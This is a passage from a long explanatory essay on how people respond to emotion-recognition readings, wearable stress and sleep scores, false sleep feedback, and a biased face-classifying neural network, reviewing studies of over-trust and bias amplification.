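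Each visitor went home with a souvenir postcard showing a chart of their slider ratings, their own words about each painting, and a sentence generated from the camera's data. The sentence began "It seems like this experience has left you", and on one card it went on to describe the visitor as very frustrated and very engaged, and as having enjoyed the experience somewhat. The question "Do you think this is actually what you felt?" was printed at the bottom.

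### How the software arrived at "frustrated"

The software tracked five facial movements and head movement. It calculated enjoyment from raised cheeks and a smile, and frustration from a raised upper lip, a raised chin and head movement. It calculated engagement from all five facial movements and head movement. The designers chose these three states partly because the software could estimate them from the movements it detected reliably.

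These definitions make some errors likely. Everything that counts towards frustration also counts towards engagement, so the two scores will tend to be high together. Talking also moves the lips, chin and head. Of the 39 visitors the researchers interviewed, 33 had tried to answer Munch aloud, which could have raised their frustration scores whatever they felt. Two of the visitors quoted in the paper had the same reading, out of 64 possible combinations. That may be a coincidence, or the software may have given this reading to many people who talked. Benford and colleagues do not report how often each reading came up.

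### Finding a reason for the label

Of the 39 interviewees, 11 said the postcard represented what they had felt, 19 partly agreed, 2 were sceptical, and 7 have no recorded answer. So 30 of the 32 people with a recorded answer agreed at least in part. But the card also contained the visitors' own words and ratings, so someone who accepted those but rejected the camera's sentence could have counted as partly agreeing.

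The individual interviews are better evidence of what people thought of the camera. One woman had called the conversation with Munch "very touching" and a lovely feeling. When she learned that the software had rated her very frustrated, she said she had enjoyed it a lot and wondered why it thought otherwise. She then suggested it might be because the museum had fewer works on show than she had expected. Another visitor said, "I have back pain so maybe it caught that", then said they hadn't felt frustrated, but added "I think". A third laughed and said they had needed the toilet.

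None of these reasons has much to do with the few minutes the camera filmed. The card described what "this experience" had done to the visitor, so people could search the whole hour, and their own bodies, for something that fitted. Almost any museum visit includes a minor annoyance, so finding one is weak evidence that the label was right.

An invented example shows how weak. Suppose a visitor thinks there is a 20% chance that they were frustrated during the call. If they were, they have a 95% chance of being able to think of a cause. If they weren't, they still have an 80% chance of thinking of some annoyance. After they think of one, the probability that they were frustrated is

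(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.19 / 0.83 ≈ 0.23

It has risen by only three percentage points, but the visitor now has a specific story, which can feel much more convincing than so small a rise justifies. The men who kept their preferences after Valins told them the heartbeats they had heard were fake may have been in a similar position.

The visitor with back pain reached a more careful conclusion than the others. They still believed they had not felt frustrated, and supposed that the camera had detected something else. That could be true, because pain can change a person's face. But the same reasoning can explain away any wrong reading, as it did for the writer who decided that the random mood meter had detected a bad week behind their words.

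Some visitors may really have been frustrated. All but five interviewees expressed frustration with the screen on which they rated their feelings, especially the sliders. However, they had used the sliders before the camera filmed them, and none of the visitors who explained the label mentioned the sliders. A museum adviser said she believed the camera's output more than her own slider ratings. She may have trusted the camera a great deal, or she may have found the sliders a poor way to describe her feelings.

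### Why sceptics agreed with their own cards

When asked about the technology in general, visitors expressed some scepticism that systems can understand human emotions. Benford and colleagues were struck by how readily people nevertheless reconciled their accounts with the reading on their own card. They do not say how many people did both. The two attitudes can easily coexist, because a card that reads "very frustrated" makes people think about their afternoon rather than about what machines can do.

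Benford and colleagues suggest several reasons for the agreement, starting with politeness. The interviews took place in person, and people rarely insult an exhibit in front of those asking about it. This probably played some part, but visitors readily criticised the sliders, and some called the conversation with Munch "creepy" or "corny". If politeness were the main reason, they should have been more polite about those parts of the tour too.

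Visitors may also have trusted the museum. After the tour, the researchers let them donate their data or have it deleted, and only one of the 132 chose deletion. That could also mean they didn't care much about a few slider ratings. Another 65 people started the tour but didn't finish it, and they might have been less trusting.

The card showed the visitors' own ratings in a chart and the camera's results in an ordinary sentence. The chart may have made the results look scientific, but any credibility it added to the camera's results was indirect.

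Hedged wording is the most convincing of the suggested reasons why visitors accepted their readings. Phrases such as "seems like" and "somewhat" leave room for interpretation, so the Forer effect may have made the card seem more accurate. But visitors also found ways to accept "very frustrated", which is not vague.

The museum setting may have made visitors more willing to accept their readings. In the preface to Waern and Sundnes Løvlie's *Hybrid Museum Experiences* (2022), a developer at the Munch Museum and a colleague from Brighton recall that many users found the early prototypes too intrusive, too intense and too serious. The museum then looked for a better balance between intimacy and playfulness. Visitors risked nothing by agreeing with a playful souvenir, and the remark about needing the toilet may have been a joke. The same person might be more likely to dispute a reading that went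 to their employer.

### The missing comparisons

The Munch study had no comparison group, no false cards and no independent check of the camera. Without that check, nobody can say which visitors were wrong to agree with their cards. The most helpful addition would have been false cards, with half the visitors given a sentence from a stranger's card. The researchers could then have compared how often people accepted each kind. Similar rates would have meant that acceptance had little to do with what the camera measured. In the Italian museum study, most wristband wearers related to a false remark about their hearts, which suggests that many Munch visitors would have accepted a stranger's card.

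An office study did compare people's acceptance of emotion readings with their own earlier record of how they felt. In *I Didn’t Know I Looked Angry*, Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022) had 15 employees of a technology company work for a day in front of a webcam that fed an emotion-recognition tool, and note their feelings in a diary about every half hour. The next day, the researchers showed them charts of the tool's output with their diary entries on top. The employees judged the tool accurate for 183 (85%) of the 215 moments that had both kinds of data.

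Yet the tool's strongest emotion and the diary agreed on whether the person felt good, bad or neutral at only 35.4% of those moments. The diary entries were split fairly evenly among the three categories, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the employees were also judging the tool's record of their typing, mouse use and distance from the screen, which many found impressively accurate. They had also expected the tool to do badly, so they may have been generous when it did better. Kaur and colleagues raised the match with the diaries to 58.6% by using unusual peaks in each emotion and counting busy periods at the computer as positive. The second rule came partly from interviews with the same employees, so it might work less well for other people.

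The employees explained errors differently from the museum visitors. One, whom the tool often labelled angry, said she looked angry while she worked because she was short and had to look up at her screen. Another found that the tool had labelled their yawns as surprise, and said, "It's capturing the right signal, but mislabeling it". These employees decided that the tool had detected their expressions correctly but attached the wrong emotion, which is often the case, rather than inventing a feeling to match the label. But someone who thinks this way can call a reading accurate even when it names an emotion they did not have, which may account for part of the 85%.

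### Inviting people to look for errors

The Munch postcard included a single question that encouraged doubt. Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues (2024) gave people much more encouragement to disagree in *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*. Over about a week, 22 people in the United States repeatedly photographed their faces and wrote down how they felt before seeing how Morphcast, a commercial facial-analysis program, had classified the photograph. They rated the accuracy of each classification from 1 to 5 and discussed their entries in an interview at the end.

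Many visitors criticised the program, often with good reason. They pointed out that a face does not always show what someone feels, and doubted that a photograph could reveal something as complex as guilt. Several noticed that the program did worse in dim light or when they wore glasses. Two men objected to the label "disgust". One thought, "this is just my face", and the other took the label as a suggestion that he was disgusting.

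Even so, the program changed how some of them saw themselves. One woman, who was often labelled "sad" when she wasn't, concluded that this was "not really an error with the AI", because her resting face must look sad, which she had not realised before. Another said that repeated "sad" labels made her "doubt myself a little bit" and think about normative body standards. Neither accepted that she had been feeling sad, but a label can change someone's self-image even if they reject it as a description of their mood. A week of wrong labels can look like a consistent finding about their face.

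The comparison with the museum is weak evidence that inviting criticism reduces agreement. The people in the audit saw many readings in daily life, while museum visitors saw one on an outing, and the audited program used odder labels, such as "suspicious" and "longing". The researchers had also told the auditors about the risks of such software at the start. Politeness may have led some museum visitors to agree and some auditors to criticise, since criticism was plainly the purpose of the audit. Howell and colleagues also focused part of their analysis on moments when people criticised the program or called it wrong, and they give no average accuracy rating.

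Inviting museum visitors to look for errors could make them more suspicious of the cards without making them better at telling a real reading from a false one. Suppose 80% of visitors accept their own card and 70% accept a stranger's. If the invitation lowers these figures to 60% and 50%, the gap is still 10 points, so visitors are no better at telling the cards apart. If it lowers them to 75% and 30%, the gap grows to 45 points, and visitors have become much better at it. Testing this would require randomly assigning both who receives the invitation and who receives a stranger's card.

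Letting people inspect the evidence behind a reading might help more than a general invitation to doubt it. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), people saw an emotion analysis of their own messages. Over half (58.3%) appreciated the system or the idea behind it, but others found that it missed the context, and they disregarded it. Inspection can also lead people to accept part of a reading. *Speejis* (2025), a study of voice messages with automatic emotion labels, describes someone who disputed a "sad" label until the researchers played back the recording. They then heard their voice fall at the end of each sentence and understood the label, but still insisted it was "not my feeling". That conclusion seems reasonable, and hearing the recording allowed them to reach it.

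### Students' reports and the camera's readings of the same video

In *Mirror Hearts* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), 32 students watched a 15-minute video about augmented reality while a camera estimated their valence and arousal. Afterwards, before seeing the camera's results, the students marked the moments when they had felt something, using ten emojis and optional comments. They then explored a dashboard that showed their reports alongside the camera's readings and let them revisit those moments through the video and pictures of their faces.

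The students' emojis were more positive than the camera's readings. On average, a student used 2.47 excited or happy emojis for every bored or sleepy one, while the camera registered the two kinds of feeling about equally often (a ratio of 0.96, p = 0.003). Part of the gap arose because students had four excited or happy emojis to choose from and only three bored or sleepy ones. But they also used each positive emoji about twice as often as each negative one.

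Chen and colleagues suggest that students overlook boredom. A third of the students said that memory and attention affected which emotions they noticed and reported, and that they were less likely to notice or report feeling bored or sleepy. If so, the camera readings could reveal boredom that students had missed. But the model could also be wrongly labelling still faces as bored. One student had reported feeling happy to learn about a Google project, and then saw pictures in which he seemed to be "just sitting there bored". He said he had actually been intrigued and doesn't show much emotion when he watches videos. The model had only moderate accuracy on standard test data (about 0.44 for valence and 0.45 for arousal, where 1 is perfect), so its readings can't establish which explanation is right.

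In two-thirds of the moments they examined on the dashboard, students found that their own report and the camera's reading aligned in time, though the two did not necessarily name the same emotion. The students chose which moments to examine, and tended to pick those where they had written something or where the camera's graph changed.

Two students show how a written record might matter. The one who had been intrigued by the Google project could compare the camera's reading with his own comment, and he trusted the comment. Another had written nothing about a moment when the graph changed colour. "My emotions changed from some green color to purple and pink color," she said. She replayed the video to find out why, saw a cute pizza and decided it was the cause. She may well have been right, but she had accepted that her emotions had changed before she looked for a reason, much as the museum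 visitors did.

Chen and colleagues propose using AI to prompt students to report more of their negative emotions. This would help if students are forgetting that they were bored. But if the camera is mistaking still faces for bored ones, the prompts would lead some students to search a 15-minute video for a dull moment, and most of them would find one. Their reports would then match the camera's readings better, which would make those readings seem correct.

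## Sleep and stress scores from consumer wearables

The museum visitors saw a single reading of their feelings, whereas a smartwatch can show its owner a new reading every few minutes for years, mostly of stress, tiredness or recovery. People treat a sleep score as a statement about how rested they should feel, even though it isn't strictly an emotion label. Sleep scores are also useful to researchers, who can give people false ones and then test how well they perform as well as asking how they feel.

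### From heartbeats to a score

Most of these scores depend on heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. At rest, the vagus nerve keeps adjusting the heart's pace as a person breathes, so the gaps between beats vary. When something arouses the person, the nerve's influence weakens, and the heart beats faster and more evenly.

A common measure is the square root of the average squared difference between each gap between heartbeats and the next. If four successive gaps last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 50, so the measure is √((50² + 60² + 50²) / 3), or about 54 milliseconds. Gaps of 700, 710, 705 and 712 milliseconds give about 8 milliseconds. A watch would use many more beats, and would tend to give the second pattern a higher stress score.

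Garmin's stress score combines heart rate, heart-rate variability and activity into a number from 0 to 100, which the watch updates every three minutes. Garmin describes scores up to 25 as rest and higher scores as low, medium or high stress. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, point out that the company behind the algorithm has not published enough detail for others to reproduce it.

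The watch gives no stress score while it detects exercise, but the heart can keep beating fast for some time after a run. Drinking alcohol in the evening raises the heart rate and lowers its variability during the night, and a fever has similar effects. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which Garmin stress scores rose temporarily after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects.

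Watches estimate sleep mostly from movement and heart rate, because they can't record brain waves as a sleep laboratory does. Someone who lies awake without moving can therefore look asleep, and a review that Siepe and colleagues cite suggests that Garmin watches may overestimate how long people sleep. The Oura ring and the Whoop band use overnight heart-rate variability and other measurements to produce a "readiness" or "recovery" score, which many owners consult before deciding how hard to train. Garmin's version, Body Battery, is supposed to show how much energy the body has left. It depends on sleep, exercise and the stress score, so anything that distorts the stress score can distort Body Battery too.

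### How closely the scores match what people report

Siepe and colleagues compared Garmin's scores with students' own ratings. A large group of students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and answered four short phone surveys a day. They rated their current stress and tiredness, and each morning how well they had slept, on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers tested whether a student's watch score was higher than usual when their rating was higher than usual. The associations below are standardised, so 0 means no link and 1 would be a perfect match.

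| Student's rating | Watch's measure | Students analysed | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score | 730 | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | Body Battery | 781 | −0.082 |
| Sleep quality | Hours of sleep | 709 | 0.26 |

A high Body Battery is meant to indicate energy, so its link with tiredness should be negative. That link is weak, and the link for stress is close to zero. When students rated their stress one point higher, their watch score was only 0.49 points higher out of 100, so going from "not at all" stressed to "very much" would correspond to a rise of about 3 points. Time of day made far more difference: scores were about 19 points higher at the midday survey than at the morning one.

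The researchers averaged the watch's scores over periods from 15 minutes to four hours, before, around and after each survey, and the association was weak every time. Careless ratings can't explain the weak association either. If half the variation in the ratings were random error, correcting for it would raise the association only from 0.026 to about 0.037.

The score could do somewhat better with other people or newer watches. The students were not very stressed, with an average rating of 2.4 out of 7, and the study had excluded people with moderate or severe depression. Larger swings in stress might be easier to detect. The watch was also an old model, from 2018 according to the5krunner's *Garmin Vivosmart can't measure stress* (2025).

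The design of the score may be part of the problem. About 57% of the stress scores fell in the "rest" range, and Siepe and colleagues found a break in the distribution at 25, the highest score that counts as rest. They speculate that the company wanted to avoid telling people too often that they were stressed. That might make the watch more pleasant to own, but would make the score less accurate.

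The strength of the link also varies widely between students. The model uses a bell curve for this variation, with an average of 0.49 points and a standard deviation of 1.29. If that curve is right, about 35% of people would have a stress score that tends to fall slightly when they feel more stressed. For a few, the score would rise by 3 points or more for each point on the rating scale, which might be of some use to them. Owners can't tell which group they are in without recording how they feel.

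These results also suggest that the students seldom looked at the watch's stress score or ignored it when they answered. If they had checked it before each survey and given it a weight of just 0.1 in their answers, those answers would have had a correlation of about 0.11 with the score even if it were useless. People who buy a watch to track their stress may behave differently.

According to Khaleej Times' *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds*, Garmin acknowledges that interpreting stress is not straightforward. Siepe and colleagues do not conclude that the score is worthless. Bodily arousal could help predict someone's later mental health even if it doesn't match how stressed they feel, because it adds information that their ratings leave out. But for a wearer who wants to know how stressed they are right now, the score deserves, on average, almost no weight.

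Watches track sleep better than stress. When students rated their sleep one point higher than usual, their watches recorded about 20 more minutes of it. The match is far from perfect, but a person can sleep for a long time and still sleep badly. A laboratory can also check how long someone slept, which the sleeper couldn't observe. Watch data can therefore show that a person is wrong about their sleep more easily than it can show that they are wrong about their stress.

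### False sleep scores

*Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning* (Draganich and Erdal, 2014) describes the best-known experiment with false sleep scores. The experimenter persuaded 50 students that a machine could tell how well they had slept. The students first rated their sleep from 1 to 10, then heard a short lesson explaining that adults normally spend 20 to 25% of their sleep in the REM stage and that people who get less do worse on tests of learning and memory. The experimenter attached electrodes, claimed that the readings would reveal last night's REM sleep, and pretended to calculate the result on a spreadsheet. Half the students, chosen at random, were told that they had spent 16.2% of the night in REM sleep, and the other half were told 28.7%. The experimenter added that people's own impressions of their sleep are a poor guide to its quality.

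The students then took a test in which they heard a new number every 1.6 seconds and had to add it to the one before. Those given the low REM figure averaged 22 correct answers, and those given the high figure averaged 35. How well the students thought they had slept made no difference. The gap is about two standard deviations, which is suspiciously large for a single remark about sleep. The experimenter knew which figure each student had received and may have influenced them unintentionally.

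Draganich and Erdal therefore repeated the experiment with 114 new students, 56 of whom received a false figure. This time the students took four tests, given by someone who did not know the study's hypotheses.

| Test | Average score after "16.2% REM" | Average score after "28.7% REM" | Published norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers (first experiment) | 22.1 | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| Adding numbers (repeat) | 26.2 | 32.2 | 36.0 |
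| Listing words that start with a given letter | 43.9 | 51.0 | 43.5 |
| Matching symbols to numbers | 59.8 | 64.2 | 61.9 |
| Repeating digits | 7.1 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

The effect on adding numbers shrank to about 0.8 standard deviations, which is still large (p = 0.005). The difference in listing words was less certain (p = 0.04) and would not be significant after correcting for the four tests. The other two tests showed no significant difference. Draganich and Erdal had expected none in repeating digits, because losing sleep rarely affects that task.

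Draganich and Erdal gave the other 58 students no false figure and used them to check for a demand effect. They tested whether students who knew the study was about sleep would perform in line with how they thought they had slept. The correlations were not significant, but the check was weak. Among the 29 students who answered only the question about sleep, the correlation with the adding test was 0.31, not far below the 0.38 between the false figure and the same test in the main groups. More importantly, nobody had told these students to expect a bad result. A student who has just been told that they slept badly, and that people who sleep badly do worse, knows what the researchers expect. They may also give up sooner on a stressful test.

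The false figure probably affected more than students' answers on a rating scale, but it may have done so by changing how hard they tried. The experiment does not show that a good score can replace sleep, since the researchers did not keep anyone awake. The Conversation's *Think positively about sleep by all means* points out that sleep loss also affects stress hormones, metabolism and immunity, which the experiment did not measure.

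*Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (2020) more directly compares the effects of believed and actual sleep. Sixteen healthy people had eight hours in bed one night and five the next. Their clock ran fast, slow or at normal speed, so some of them were misled about how long they had been in bed. Researchers then measured their sleepiness and how quickly they responded to sounds. As the title indicates, people's beliefs about their sleep affected their performance, but the study was small and exploratory.

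A trial with people who have insomnia came closer to ordinary use of a watch. Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, gave 63 people a wrist device that records movement and has a built-in diary. When they got up, the device showed them a false figure for their sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep. Of the 63, 32 chosen at random saw a bad figure and the other 31 saw a good one. Participants rated how they felt just before seeing the figure, at noon, at 3 pm and in the laboratory that evening.

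By evening, the people given the bad figure felt less alert (by 0.79 standard deviations) and more sleepy and tired (by 0.55) than the people given the good figure. Those given the good figure also had a larger rise in positive mood by noon. However, the two groups performed almost the same on a test of basic vigilance (a difference of 0.12). Gavriloff and colleagues conclude that the false feedback biased how people judged their daytime symptoms.

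People may have felt the same but described it differently, or they may have felt more tired without responding more slowly. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect on vigilance. Its results may also differ from those of the student experiments because the students took their tests straight after the false figure and a lesson on how poor sleep harms performance, whereas the people with insomnia took theirs at the end of the day. An earlier experiment, *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia* (Semler and Harvey, 2005), also found that 22 people with insomnia had worse days when they were told on waking that they had slept badly, although movement recordings showed that they had slept no worse on those nights.

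Healthy sleepers may be harder to influence. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022), 54 people kept sleep diaries for a week and then received an email with a score supposedly calculated from the diaries by an algorithm. Some got 92 out of 100 in green with a smiling face, and others got 22 in red with an unhappy one. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much their minds raced at bedtime, how they slept over the following week or how anxious they felt.

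This pilot study does not contradict the results from people with insomnia, because it did not measure how alert or tired people felt on the day they saw the score. People may also have been less impressed by a score based on their own diaries than by one that seemed to come from a sensor. And they may not have been good sleepers, since they averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire on which scores above 5 usually indicate poor sleep. The result suggests that one bad score won't ruin a week's sleep, but the study did not test the effect of seeing a new score every morning, as people who wear a watch do.

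### When wearers trust themselves instead

Outside experiments, people often notice that their watch's data doesn't match their own experience. Dritsa and Houben (2025), in *The Data-Expectation Gap*, studied such mismatches through online product reviews, interviews and people's use of smartwatches in daily life. A mismatch can be ordinary, such as a poor sleep score after a restful night, and it can even be welcome. They cite a case in which a watch that its owner wasn't wearing counted vibrations from construction work as steps and awarded a badge for 30,000 of them. The owner then felt motivated to walk another 5,000 to earn the next badge. They also cite research on exercise in which people who were highly aware of their bodies trusted their feelings over the device and used it mainly to confirm what they already thought.

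Trusting a confident judgement makes sense if confidence reflects accuracy. Someone who knows their own stress well makes small errors in judging it, so under the reliance formula they should give the device less weight. But people can be confident and wrong, and this is more likely with hours of sleep than with how stressed they feel. The same person might therefore do well to ignore their watch's stress score but use its estimate of how long they slept.

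Repeated mismatches between a tracker's data and users' feelings can destroy trust. Dritsa and Houben cite work by Ding and colleagues (2021) that linked such mismatches to mistrust among people using stress trackers, partly because users did not know that bodily and felt stress can differ. Other research they cite found that these mismatches can lead people to abandon their devices. One person who had bought a heart-rate monitor to help manage their anxiety stopped using it after hearing that it was inaccurate. Most people in Kersten-van Dijk's three-week field study also stopped using their stress tracker before the end.

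Garmin's score matched the students' ratings poorly, so distrusting a stress score is often reasonable. But people tend to decide whether to trust one by comparing a few readings with how they feel, which is a poor test. Suppose someone feels calm 70% of the time and their watch shows "rest" 57% of the time, with no connection between the two. They will still match about 53% of the time (0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.43). An owner who looks mostly in quiet moments will see a match even more often, so whether they trust the watch may depend largely on when they check it.

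People who give up a device also lose its better measurements along with the worse ones. Those who still wear a tracker after a year are disproportionately people whose scores matched how they felt or who didn't mind when they didn't match, so a survey of current users will overstate how well the device works for people in general.

### Feeling worse after a low score

Even committed users can find a low score upsetting. In *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You*, Ibrahim, Beaumont and Strohacker (2026) interviewed 17 regular exercisers who had used a Whoop band or an Oura ring for at least three months. One man, Brian, used to check his recovery score first thing in the morning and "started creating anxiety around that score". He felt negative as soon as he saw a low number, while a high one lifted his mood. He later began to put off looking because he felt the score was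 distorting his own sense of how well he had recovered.

Brian put off looking at his score, which let him judge his own recovery first. Researchers should likewise collect a rating before they show a label. Another participant, Letty, asked herself whether she actually felt like the 80 out of 100 on her ring.

The interviews can't show how common such reactions are, and some of the most striking accounts describe other people. One participant said mismatches didn't bother him, but his partner would feel she was "not set up to have a great day". Another gave her impression that some people decide a low score has ruined everything. Many participants said the scores validated how they already felt or rewarded their healthy habits. That may be a benefit, but someone who values a score because it agrees with them hasn't learned much from it.

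How the device presents a score seems to add to its effect. Whoop uses yellow for average recovery and red for below average, but one participant said that most people take red to mean "really bad" and that he would assume he was ill. Oura's scale from 0 to 100 reminded several people of school. One wanted at least 80 and felt that she had failed if she got less. By that standard, a drop from 82 to 78 would count as failing, even though it may be only ordinary variation.

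Sleep scores are particularly risky because trying harder to sleep tends to keep people awake. Clinicians use the word orthosomnia for an excessive preoccupation with perfect sleep, which often involves trying to improve the figures on a tracker. According to the editorial *Orthosomnia*, it is not yet an established disorder and is associated with perfectionism, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and health anxiety. These associations do not show that trackers cause orthosomnia, since perfectionists may be more inclined to track their sleep. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* reports that little is known about how people with orthosomnia behave from day to day, and one of the main descriptions of them covers only three cases.

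### What users say they gain

Most users report no harm. *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions* (Dion, Porteous and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021 survey of 1,200 Canadians, 231 of whom had used a wearable to monitor their sleep. Of these users, 43.6% said it had a positive effect on their stress, 4.3% said it had a negative effect, 49% said it had none, and 3% said the effect varied. Their answers about its effect on their sleep were almost the same.

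The question was skewed towards positive answers. People could choose "somewhat positive", "positive" or "very positive", but the only option for a bad effect was "negative". Someone whom the device had made slightly more tense may well have picked "no impact".

*Sleep in the age of technology* (Berge, Lundekvam and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian survey that asked about benefits and harms separately, found more worry. It questioned 1,002 adults, 461 of whom had used a sleep app, mostly on a smartwatch. About 48% of these users said they had learned a lot about their sleep, but only 13% said the app had improved it. About 16% said it had made them more worried about their sleep, and 13% said it had made them stressed about it. Among people aged 18 to 35, 23% reported this stress, compared with 2% of those over 65. People with insomnia reported more negative effects than people without it,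 by 1.4 points on a scale from 5 to 25. This fits the experiments, in which false scores influenced people with insomnia more clearly than healthy sleepers. Only a fifth of the people invited took part, so these figures are approximate.

Users' reports that a wearable helped them can't establish that it caused the improvement, because nobody knows how they would have felt without it. People often buy a tracker when things are going badly. If someone's stress normally varies around 5 out of 10 and they buy a watch in a week when it reaches 8, their stress will probably be lower a month later even if they don't wear it. The reports are still good evidence that users like the device, and some users may well be calmer because of it.

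Over-trust can also inflate the benefit that people report. A user who wonders whether the watch has helped may see on its graph that the stress score has fallen and conclude that they are less stressed. Dion and colleagues acknowledge that some users may similarly have answered questions about sleep from their device's summaries instead of their own impressions. Apparent harms need the same caution. Canadian users slept about an hour less than non-users, but poor sleep may have been the reason they bought a tracker.

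Trials that randomize who receives accurate feedback, or when, can provide stronger evidence. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers* describes a trial in which workers wore a sleep tracker and an app decided at random, with a 50% chance each time, whether to send them feedback on their sleep. The researchers could compare how the same person slept with and without the feedback, and test whether it made more difference to workers whose sleep was irregular. Because the timing was random, a good week or enthusiasm for the device could not easily explain a difference.

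Accurate feedback can reduce worry. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier study of people with insomnia who thought they took longer to fall asleep than they did. When they saw their mistake in data from a movement sensor, they became less anxious about their sleep. The sensor could help because it could measure what they were wrong about. A stress score can't reassure someone who feels tense in the same way, because there is no comparable fact for it to measure.

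## A biased classifier and people's judgements of emotional faces

Over-reliance is much easier to measure in judgements of other people's faces than in stress scores, because judgements of faces can have a known correct answer. An experimenter can assemble pictures that are more sad than happy by design, show people a machine's answer, and check whether they follow it when it is wrong.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people 12 faces at a time for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces came from a series of 50 that blended a sad and a happy photograph of the same person, numbered from 1 (fully sad) to 50 (fully happy). If the 12 numbers averaged less than 25.5, the right answer was "more sad". Exactly half the sets were sadder, so a group that answered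 "more sad" more than half the time was biased. The right answers were based only on the expressions in the pictures, not on what anyone felt when the photographs were taken.

### How a network turned 53% into 65%

Fifty people each judged 100 sets of faces and answered "more sad" for 53% of them. This bias was strongest at the start and mostly faded with practice. Their answers were also noisy and matched the answer key only 63% of the time.

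Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network, a model that learns from labelled examples, on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were more sad, it classified 65% as more sad. The same kind of network reached 96% accuracy when trained on the correct answers, so it could classify the faces.

The bias grew because training rewards a network for matching as many of people's answers as possible. Suppose the network can't tell some of the sets apart, and people called 53% of those sets sad. Labelling a random 53% of them "sad" would match people's answers 50.2% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²), while labelling all of them "sad" would match 53% of the time. Training therefore favours labelling them all "sad", which turns a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 50.

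This should matter most when the answers are noisy, because the network then has little else to learn from. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on different answers with the same small bias.

| Answers used for training | Bias in the answers | Bias in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, except for a few switched to "sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
| Given by people | 3 points | 15 points |
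| Random, with slightly more "sad" than "happy" | 3 points | 50 points |

The middle row is what one would expect if the network couldn't decide about 30% of the sets and called them all sad.

People who learned from other people's answers did not amplify the bias in this way. After seeing 100 of the original answers, another 50 people called 54.8% of new sets sad, which was not significantly different from the original group's rate. They judged only ten new sets each, so this figure is imprecise.

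### Working with the biased network

A new group of 50 people first judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. For each of 300 more sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the network's answer was different and 0.3% of the time when it was the same.

Their first answers also changed, although they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that set. On average, 56.3% of first answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last, so people had picked up the network's bias and were not just copying its answers.

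The faces did not necessarily look sadder to participants. Someone whose partner calls two-thirds of the sets sad might reasonably conclude that most are, and answer "sad" when unsure. Glickman and Sharot accept that learning from a seemingly superior partner can be rational.

When the network disagreed with them, people changed their answer a third of the time, which was not obviously too often either. The network matched the answer key 66% of the time, slightly more often than the original participants. But its "happy" answers were more reliable than its "sad" ones. Its accuracy and bias imply that it called about 81% of the sadder sets sad, but also 49% of the happier ones. If people were right 63% of the time without any bias, and their errors were independent of the network's, the network was right in about 61% of the disagreements where it answered "happy" and 49% of those where it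 answered "sad". So people should have deferred more readily when it answered "happy". In about two-thirds of the disagreements, though, it would have answered "sad", and switching to that answer would not have made people more accurate.

The experiment did not include a final block without the network, so it can't show how long the bias lasted. Two experiments on other topics suggest that such a bias can persist after people stop seeing the AI's output. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of them white men. When these people later chose the most likely financial manager from six photographs, they picked the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, describe one of their earlier studies, in which people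 classified images of fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. The participants kept making the AI's mistakes after the help stopped, although the task was easy enough to do well alone.

### Human and AI partners

Glickman and Sharot also varied who supplied the partner's answers and what people believed about the partner. Each combination had 50 participants.

| Source of the partner's answers | What people were told | Answers changed after disagreement | Increase in "more sad" first answers |
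|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The stated source of an answer had the larger effect on whether people changed their own. They switched to other people's answers almost three times as often when they thought an AI had produced them. This is good evidence of over-trust, because describing the answers as an AI's did not make them more accurate.

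The source of the answers had the clearer effect on the bias people acquired. People who thought the network was a person changed their answers half as often, but still became more biased. A user may therefore pick up a machine's general bias even while resisting its individual answers.

People may defer less to AI when a task seems to require understanding emotion. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* found that people thought an AI was more confident than a human in visual detection tasks, but found no reliable difference when the task was categorising emotions. It suggests that people may doubt machines' ability to recognise emotions because machines have none themselves. Judging the average emotion of 12 faces in half a second is closer to estimating a quantity than to understanding a friend, so the Glickman and Sharot results may overstate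 how readily people would defer to AI about a friend's mood.

### Accurate, biased and noisy partners

Glickman and Sharot used moving dots instead of faces to compare accurate and inaccurate algorithms. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of the dots were moving to the right. Each person worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one whose estimates averaged 25 points too high, and a noisy one whose errors were about as large on average but went in both directions. People again gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's.

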